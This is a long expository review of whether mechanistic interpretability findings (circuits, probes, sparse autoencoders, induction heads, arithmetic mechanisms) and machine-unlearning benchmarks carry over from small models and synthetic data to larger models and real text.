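# Do Interpretability and Unlearning Results Hold for Larger Models and Real Data?

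## What it means for a result to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside a neural network turns its input into its output. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular information from a network after training. Researchers in both fields do much of their work on small models, on test sets they made themselves, or on text written by another language model, because these are cheap and easy to control. The models in everyday use are far larger and learned from a vast, disorderly body of human writing. A finding from the first setting may not hold in the second, and researchers can't check whether it does until they have stated clearly what was found.

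### The vocabulary

A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the description that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give, a transformer represents each token of the text as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and revises the vector layer by layer:

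h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and f(i, l) is what its feed-forward network adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The network uses the vector after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a given input. Training sets its parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. A "70M" model has 70 million parameters.

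An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each token, it assigns weights that sum to one across that token and those before it, then copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. If a head processing "the cat sat" puts 0.9 of its weight on "cat" when it reaches "sat", it is attending mainly to the previous token at that point.

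A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one task. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". Two attention heads are enough for this task. A previous-token head adds to the vector at "urs" the information that "D" came just before. An induction head at the final "D" then uses that information to make "urs" a likelier continuation.

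To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with zero, its average value, or its value on another input, and then observe what the model predicts. Without the previous-token head, "urs" should become less likely. Activation patching is a similar but more careful method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three runs. The first uses the original, or clean, prompt, the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and the third swaps a single component's activation between the two. Putting the corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The choice of replacement value can change which circuit researchers find.

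A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as whether a film review is favourable. A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for deception scores ten deceptive and ten honest answers, which form a hundred pairs. If the deceptive answer gets the higher score in 85 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so it can stay high on new text even when the cut-off that researchers chose on the old text no longer works.

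A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Ideally, the token "dog" would activate features for "animal" and "pet" and leave thousands of others off.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as medical questions and answers. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) distinguish unlearning from three other methods. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve the same result but is prohibitively expensive. Pruning deletes parameters without targeting any particular knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities. Suppose a publisher wants one novel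 removed from a model. The novel is the forget set, and other books, on which the model should behave as before, can serve as the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its error on the forget set, and Lizzo and Heck describe it as notoriously unstable at scale.

### The gaps between study and use

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" as an architecture together with a set of initial parameters and a training dataset. Every interpretability study examines one or a few instances, but its readers usually want to know about others. Those others can differ in architecture, size, training data, or the random numbers from which training started. Trott treats size as part of architecture, but it is listed separately here because so many studies vary only size. The text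 used to analyse or test the trained model can also differ, though Trott mentions this only as a possible addition to his definition.

In practice, these gaps tend to occur together. A present-day commercial model differs from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in size, architecture and training data. If researchers look for a GPT-2 circuit in the commercial model and don't find it, they can't tell which difference is responsible. This is why the Pythia models appear so often in the literature. They vary in size but share the same training corpus, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. The gap in analysis text takes the least work to study because it doesn't require a second model, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

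### Four claims that pass for one

Suppose a researcher finds a previous-token head in a small model, and a colleague reports that the finding "holds" in a model a hundred times larger. The colleague may mean any of the following.

1. The method still works: the same search, run afresh on the larger model, returns a usable answer.
2. The same kind of mechanism appears: some head in the larger model passes on information about the preceding token in the same way.
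3. The same component does the job: the head sits in the corresponding place.
4. The same numbers hold: the head puts the same share of its weight on the previous token, say, or its removal costs the same amount of accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, on a copying task in which the model sees A B C D … A B C and must produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training corpus and added a control condition that sampled tokens by frequency. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. From the diagrams alone, the models would appear to copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

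But a circuit found on one band mostly worked on the others. In every model above 70M, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. So as far as the tests could tell, the mechanism stayed the same, while the exact circuit found varied with the text and with chance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the experimenters trained small transformers on a task with two rules that use separate groups of components, and the same procedure distinguished the two. Their evidence covers one very simple task and a smaller repetition on subject–verb agreement, in models that are tiny by current standards. It does not cover individual token positions or features inside a component.

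In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, circuits found on one variant of a task accounted for the model's behaviour on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The two findings are probably compatible, because swapping a common token for a rare one does not change the copying problem, whereas a new variant of a sentence may give the model other cues. Still, even a single model evidently does not always use the same mechanism for different variants of a task.

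Whether the same component does the job also depends on what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that when circuits were made of larger units, a large part of each example's circuit came from one common set of components. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, since removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred from example to example made up only a small fraction of each circuit.

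Numerical results are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on how they are measured. Researchers can test a circuit by keeping only the connections that the search selected, or by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two studies may therefore report similar or different figures for reasons unrelated to the models they tested.

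### In what respects two models can correspond

Trott asks what it could mean for two models to have "the same" circuit, and answers with five axes along which a claim about one may correspond to a claim about the other. His own test case is the head that attends to the previous token. He scores a head by the average weight it places there,

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a text of n tokens. An R of 0.8 means that the head gives, on average, 80% of its attention to the token just before. The five axes turn "this head attends to the previous token" into five different claims about other models.

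| Axis | The claim about previous-token heads |
|---|---|
| Functional | Every model in the group contains a head that does this, wherever it sits. |
| Positional | The head sits in the same layer (absolute position), or at the same fraction of the model's depth (relative position). |
| Developmental | The head appears at the same point in training, for instance after two billion tokens. |
| Relational | The head stands in the same relation to other parts, for instance by supplying an induction head in a later layer. |
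| Configurational | The head's parameters occupy the same region of the space of possible parameters. |

Some of these claims are much more plausible than others, even before any experiment. Heads within a layer of a standard transformer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same thing in two models with different random initializations. A shared relative depth is more reasonable to expect. The relational claim is appealing because induction heads need something like a previous-token head to work. In Trott's experiment on small Pythia models, the time at which previous-token heads appeared was much more consistent than their location.

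Trott does not claim that the list is complete, and he considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function. He thinks the other axes add confidence and detail. That seems right, but function is also the easiest axis to overclaim on. Two systems can achieve the same end by different means, as Trott notes with a comparison to evolutionary biology, so a shared function does not establish a shared mechanism. A high R does not establish even a function, because it measures where a head attends and not how the rest of the model uses the result. Testing that use would require ablation, and Trott says he did not investigate it.

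Even if the search for circuits becomes automatic and researchers can analyse every new model from scratch, they will still need a standard for when two circuits count as the same. Trott argues that someone would still have to say how the resulting circuits agree or differ. The previous experiments also suggest that if an automated search returns a different circuit on each run, its output can't be interpreted without such a standard.

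### What a stated quantity settles

A separate question is how strong a claim the evidence supports about even one model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers leave unclear what they measured, then describe it in causal language that the measurement doesn't support. They propose starting with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. An estimand is identifiable when the available evidence and stated assumptions are enough to determine it. Explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart form an equivalence class, and researchers should limit their claims to the class as a whole.

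They sort questions by a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. On the lowest rung, association, a researcher observes that the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, which supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. On the next rung, intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations and finds that the refusal rate changes, which supports a claim about the effect of that change under the test conditions. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether a given change would have produced a refusal for one particular prompt that got past the model's defences. Answering that requires a model of everything that stays fixed while the change happens.

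The reason is that an earlier layer might carry a confounding property, such as the presence of violent words, that influences both the activations under study and the refusal. A probe would then predict refusals very well even if nothing downstream used the activations it reads. It would also fail on harmful requests that are politely worded, so the mistake about causes would lead to a failure to generalise. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding by Elazar and colleagues that how easily a probe could extract a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task.

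Interventions leave a gap of their own. If patching a head changes how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, the head makes a difference under that patch. It does not follow that the head is *the* mechanism, since another route may serve equally well, and the many interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia are a case in point. With SAEs the difficulty lies in the training objective. In its standard form the SAE minimises

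‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

where φ turns the activation a into features, ψ turns the features back into an activation, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The first term alone cannot pick out one set of features, since any reversible remixing of them reconstructs the activation equally well. The penalty narrows the field, but several different sparse solutions can still score about the same. Automatic explanations of the features do not settle the matter either: they can score well even on random structure, which is a warning to anyone who takes "the method still works" to mean that there was something to find.

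Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Language models labelled the claims, and humans checked some of the labels. When seven models repeated the classification, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The count also depends heavily on how single verbs are classified. The labelling instructions place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The figure is therefore better evidence that the field lacks agreed terms than that half its claims are overstated.

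Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, another position paper, make a related demand with the motto "Validation is not identification". They argue that a high score on a faithfulness test shows what happened when the experimenters intervened, but not why that should single out one mechanism. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that would justify that conclusion: the chosen components cover every causal route, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the behavioural score reflects the property of interest. They found no section setting out such assumptions in a hand-picked sample of ten papers or in a further thirty. For the thirty, however, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found such a section in the body of a paper.

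Suppose researchers follow all of this advice and choose the estimand "the mean R of this head in Pythia-160M, at the end of training, over the sentences of this collection of stories". It specifies the quantity, the model and the text, so two laboratories should get the same value unless one makes an error, and nobody can mistake that value for the effect of removing the head. But the value doesn't show whether the head has a high R on computer code, or whether a model ten times larger contains such a head. A broader estimand, such as the share of all transformers above ten billion parameters that have at least one head with R over 0.5, would be just as exact. Nobody could estimate it properly, though, because existing models are not a random sample of the possible ones; as Trott observes, they are products of particular research and commercial interests.

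Joshi and colleagues recommend transportability, a theory from causal inference about when an effect found in one population holds in another. Applying it requires knowing the relevant differences between the two populations, but for a small and a large language model, those differences are mostly what the experiments would have to find out. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether transportability criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, where the edit will hold.

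A claim's rung doesn't determine how widely the claim holds. An association can hold across many models, and a probe that correctly ranks deceptive answers in all of them is a useful alarm whatever the models do with the information. A well-established causal effect can disappear when the wording changes, as the results on task variants suggest. Neel Nanda and colleagues, whose pragmatic view Joshi and colleagues discuss, would judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. The reply is that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which the method would succeed there but fail in the case that matters. That reply is sound, but researchers still have to run the tests that would rule those explanations out. A stated estimand is therefore necessary for knowing whether a result has carried over, but it doesn't ensure that the result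 will.

### Four benchmarks for unlearning

The claim that a model has forgotten something also has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the model should forget, how it learned it, and which test counts. Four benchmarks that recur in the unlearning literature differ on these points. Two use injected knowledge, which experimenters add by fine-tuning so that they can remove it later. The other two target pretrained knowledge, which the model learned from its original training corpus.

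TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 machine-written question-and-answer pairs each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove 1, 5 or 10% of the authors, with the rest as the retain set. Because the authors do not exist, a model fine-tuned only on the retain set shows how a model never trained on the removed authors would behave.

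MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) also begins with fine-tuning, but on human-written text, with BBC news articles in one part and the Harry Potter novels in the other. Its six criteria cover word-for-word reproduction, recall of the content, signs that the text was in the training data, performance on the retain set, and how well a method handles larger forget sets and successive removal requests.

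WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of about 3,700 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers don't plant this knowledge in the model for the test. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the model's accuracy falls towards the 25% expected from guessing while its scores on general tests stay the same.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) uses 200 famous people as unlearning targets. The experimenter gets only the model and a person's name, with no forget set or retain set, and has to work out what to train on. The tests include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, prompts designed to elicit the knowledge indirectly, and questions about neighbouring facts that the model should still answer.

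## Findings from toy models, looked for later in large ones

Researchers can analyze a very small model almost completely, so many of the best-known mechanisms come from transformers with one or two layers. Researchers have since looked for induction heads, an algorithm that performs addition, and the features of sparse autoencoders in larger models trained for general use, and each finding held in part.

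### Induction heads

Researchers first found the pair of attention heads that continues "Mr D" with "urs" in two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how the pair works. At each position, the previous-token head stores information about the token before it. At the final "D", the induction head compares the current token with this stored information. The match is at the earlier "urs", so the induction head attends there and raises the model's score for "urs" as the next token.

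A one-layer model can't form an induction head, because the head needs the output of another head in an earlier layer. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads using a random sequence of tokens shown to the model twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

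They also proposed that induction heads, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones, which they measured as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 500th token and the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated (removed) heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short stretch early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same stretch. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. In small models, removing the heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning.

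Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They warned that something else might cause the correlations in large models. Two other groups soon described a candidate, function-vector heads. Copying can't complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" with "dry", because that word appears nowhere in the prompt. But the outputs of function-vector heads, averaged over many antonym prompts, act as a compact representation of the task. If researchers add this average, the function vector, to the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples,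 the model still tends to produce antonyms.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the same test on induction heads and function-vector heads in seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would pick, when the input is a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by its repetition. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a ten-example prompt so that the examples misled the model, replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how far the correct answer recovered.

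Yin and Steinhardt next ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that the model had to infer from ten examples. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. The two scores were correlated, though. The top 2% of heads on each score hardly overlapped, but in most models a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. They therefore repeated the ablations, leaving in place any head in the top 2% for the other score. In models above 1B parameters, removing induction heads then had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a great deal, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70M model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

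The result was different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. In models of more than 345M parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. So the causal finding in small models still holds for this measure, but it does not extend to learning a task from examples, which is the more common meaning of "in-context learning".

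The induction heads themselves did carry over to larger models, with similar induction scores across model sizes. In the Pythia models, they emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, and many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but to test this they would have to suppress induction heads during training.

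The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their causal effect on tasks specified through examples, but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. The evaluation tasks were different from those used for scoring but of the same general kind, so it is not very surprising that function-vector heads mattered there too. This doesn't explain why their advantage grew with model size.

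Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a model ten times larger than any of these, Llama3-70B, on a single kind of problem. The prompt gives two sequences with the same pattern, such as "cup sky cup" and "pen ant pen", followed by "dog red", and the model should answer "dog", which it did 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues found heads that carry out induction over the roles in the pattern, largely independently of which tokens fill them. This resembles the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed, but different heads perform it. Across the model's heads, the score for this role-based induction barely correlated with the standard induction score (r = 0.13) but correlated strongly with the function-vector score (r = 0.82). The strong correlation is partly expected, because Yang and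 colleagues calculated the function-vector scores on the same problems.

### Addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer trained on this task and concluded that it represents numbers as angles. Later researchers named this method the Clock algorithm.

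The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p, for several whole numbers k. For k = 1 this is the position of a hand on a dial with p marks. To add b, the hand has to turn further, and identities such as

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

give its new position. The network then assigns each possible answer c a logit, the raw score from which it computes the answer's probability:

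logit(c) ∝ Σ_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the correct remainder this happens at every k. Here is the case a = 3, b = 4, p = 5, with k = 1 and k = 2:

| Answer c | a + b − c | Term for k = 1 | Term for k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
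| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score only 0.69 below the correct one. Adding k = 2 increases the gap to 2.5, which is why several frequencies are better than one. Other researchers found that even for this toy task, some one-layer transformers use a "Pizza" algorithm instead of the Clock.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Ordinary addition has no p, but decimal numbers have cycles of their own: the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and evenness every two. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such cycles in the vectors for number tokens. They modelled each vector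 as a combination of nine quantities, namely a itself and

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this combination of a straight line and four circles a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they changed the first number in a sum, patched in the helix's approximation of the original number's vector, and measured how far the logit of the original answer recovered. At the best layer, the true vector restored 8.34 units and the helix restored 7.21. Principal component analysis, which takes the directions of greatest variation, restored 6.13 with the same number of components, and a polynomial restored 3.09.

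In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. For 27 + 38, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 gives the position within the hundred, 65. The number 165 would fall on the same point as 65 on every circle, since all four periods divide 100, so only the linear part of the helix distinguishes them.

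The larger models also represent numbers by angles, but with different periods and an added line. The evidence is weakest for the step that combines two angles into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the trigonometric identity above, but they could not isolate that computation, and they report that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. On three of five further tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal component analysis, so the vectors for numbers probably have structure that the helix does not capture.

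*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already described arithmetic quite differently in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. According to the paper, the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that individual neurons carry out, rather than a single algorithm. In the paper's example, 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as whether the first number is even. The model reaches 158 by adding up many small contributions like these, since no single rule picks it out.

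About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to recover most of Llama3-8B's performance on a given arithmetic operation. After examining the activity of important neurons, the researchers listed the types of rules they seemed to follow, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type. When the researchers ablated all neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. They could also predict from a single problem which neurons mattered for it. In models of different sizes, ablating those neurons reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of others. The rules were already the main source of accuracy in the earliest Pythia-6.9B checkpoint that did arithmetic well, so the analysis found no earlier algorithm that they had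 replaced.

These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a + b ends in 5 can be described as following a heuristic or as reading the circle with period 10. The toy formula is also a sum of terms, each of which raises the logits of many answers at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with fitted curves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which preserved about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

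The papers disagree mainly about whether the model combines the two numbers in one uniform way. Patching in a helix for the sum in late layers can't settle this, because the model has already computed the answer by then, and the vector would contain the sum whatever method produced it. The evidence would have to come from layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J, where the unexplained step takes place. Both papers also study only numbers that form a single token. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into digits and must do something more to add them.

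### The features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers soon applied SAEs to large models. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used them on a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Dictionaries, the sets of directions that SAEs learn, grew to millions of entries, and the error fell predictably as they grew. In the terms of the previous section, the method still works. It is harder to tell whether a larger dictionary contains more of the things the model represents.

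Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a reason why it might not. Their argument requires a distinction between the features that exist in the model and the latents, the units of the SAE that are supposed to match them. Let feature i occur in a fraction p_i of activations, and let n_i of the SAE's N latents serve that feature. If each latent serves only one feature, training amounts to choosing the n_i that minimise

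Σ p_i·L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N,

where L_i(n) is the loss that remains on feature i when n latents serve it. If a feature is simply on or off, one latent removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing. The best solution then gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and a larger SAE finds rarer ones.

Other features, such as temperature or the time of year, are continuous, and a model may represent their values along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can cover a circle with four latents, each active on one part of it, or with 24 latents, each active on a narrow arc. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss continued to fall slightly as the number of latents grew, until there were dozens. They call this increasingly fine division "tiling".

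Small gains on a common feature can outweigh a large gain on a rare one. Suppose a continuous feature occurs in 10% of activations, and adding one latent reduces its loss by 0.001. The average loss falls by 0.0001. If the latent instead represented an on-off feature present in one activation out of 100,000, and reduced its loss by 0.9, the average would fall by only 0.000009. Training would therefore use the latent for the common feature, although a researcher would learn more from the rare one.

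How much this matters at scale depends on two exponents, α and β. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as L(n) ∝ n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. The number of features discovered then grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N, if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would discover about five times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was continuous and all the others were on-off, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

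Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave like this, and some of their results suggest otherwise. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which would favour tiling. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a feature can be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic. They also reasoned that if many latents tiled one manifold, their directions would nearly coincide, but this was true of few latents in the public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that they examined.

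Their estimate of α is less convincing. They sorted the latents of Gemma SAEs by how often each one fires, found that the frequencies fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should equal −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is outside the range their model covers.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined continuous features in Llama3.1-8B with five types of SAE. For concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week, they asked how many latents it takes to reconstruct the model's representation. A compact solution would use no more latents than the manifold's space has dimensions, but reconstruction kept improving well beyond that number because the SAEs had spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents.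 When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fire on years with the same last digit and others that carry information about the decade.

This confirms that SAEs fragment continuous features in a real language model. It doesn't show that they do so at the expense of rare features, since Bhalla and colleagues used only two dictionary sizes. Bhalla and colleagues also found that latents from the same manifold need not point in similar directions. The Gemma check could therefore miss a manifold divided among a few broad latents, though it should detect one divided among thousands. Both studies used open models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't settle the question for the commercial models.

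### What a search for a known mechanism can miss

Olsson and colleagues first defined induction heads, then tested how much those heads explained. Nobody had yet described function-vector heads, so the study could not compare the two. Such an experiment can show that an expected mechanism contributes to a behaviour, but estimating its share requires knowing the alternatives.

The studies of addition have the same difficulty. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons by patterns that they could recognise, and they acknowledge that researchers often impose human abstractions on models. Each team found much of what it was looking for in GPT-J. Controls reduce the risk of seeing a pattern that isn't there. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, patching it in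 had no useful effect, so the helix can't fit just any data. But this kind of control can't rule out a different shape that nobody has tried.

A failed search is also harder to publish. If a team looks for a mechanism from a toy model in a large model and doesn't find it, the mechanism may be absent, or the method may be too crude for a model of that size. Because such results are ambiguous, many probably remain unpublished, so the published successes don't show how often findings from toy models carry over to large ones.

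Researchers can rely less on expectations by searching without choosing a concept first. Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE latents by whether they tend to fire together or to exclude one another. This recovered manifolds they already knew about, for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of error and imprecision in scientific measurements. They still call the approach a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

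## The same circuit analysis repeated over model sizes

A researcher who looks for a toy mechanism in one large model learns only about that model. Other researchers compare circuits across a series of models, keeping the task and method of analysis fixed while varying one property, such as size, amount of training, random seed, or architecture.

The method has to stay fixed because changing it can alter the circuit more than changing the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two search methods applied to the same task in the same model returned circuits with an average index of 0.23. When one of these methods was applied to two different tasks, the index was 0.56.

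### A circuit for indirect objects

Most of these comparisons include indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John at the shop with "Mary". Researchers usually score the model by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit for the task in GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters:

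1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

A few negative mover heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all of these components in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times larger. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, and worked backwards from the logits. One component, the negative mover heads, behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small these heads attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium a single negative mover head attends only to the second "John"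 and lowers its logit, and no other head contributed more to the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues then compared this circuit with the one for a second task, in which the model has to name the colour of one object in a list, such as the pencil in a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks, 25 were the same. The main difference was that the second circuit used heads pointing towards the right object instead of the S-inhibition heads, which were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit work as it does for names, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the circuit for names.

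That intervention is better evidence of reuse than the overlap is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that, with one of the search methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits can evidently overlap because they contain parts that every task needs. But most of the shared parts were feed-forward blocks, and Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads.

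*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied circuit analysis to DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Out of more than 5,000 attention heads and 80 feed-forward blocks, 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter's logit. Patching in all 45 recovered almost all of the model's performance, so the method worked at this size.

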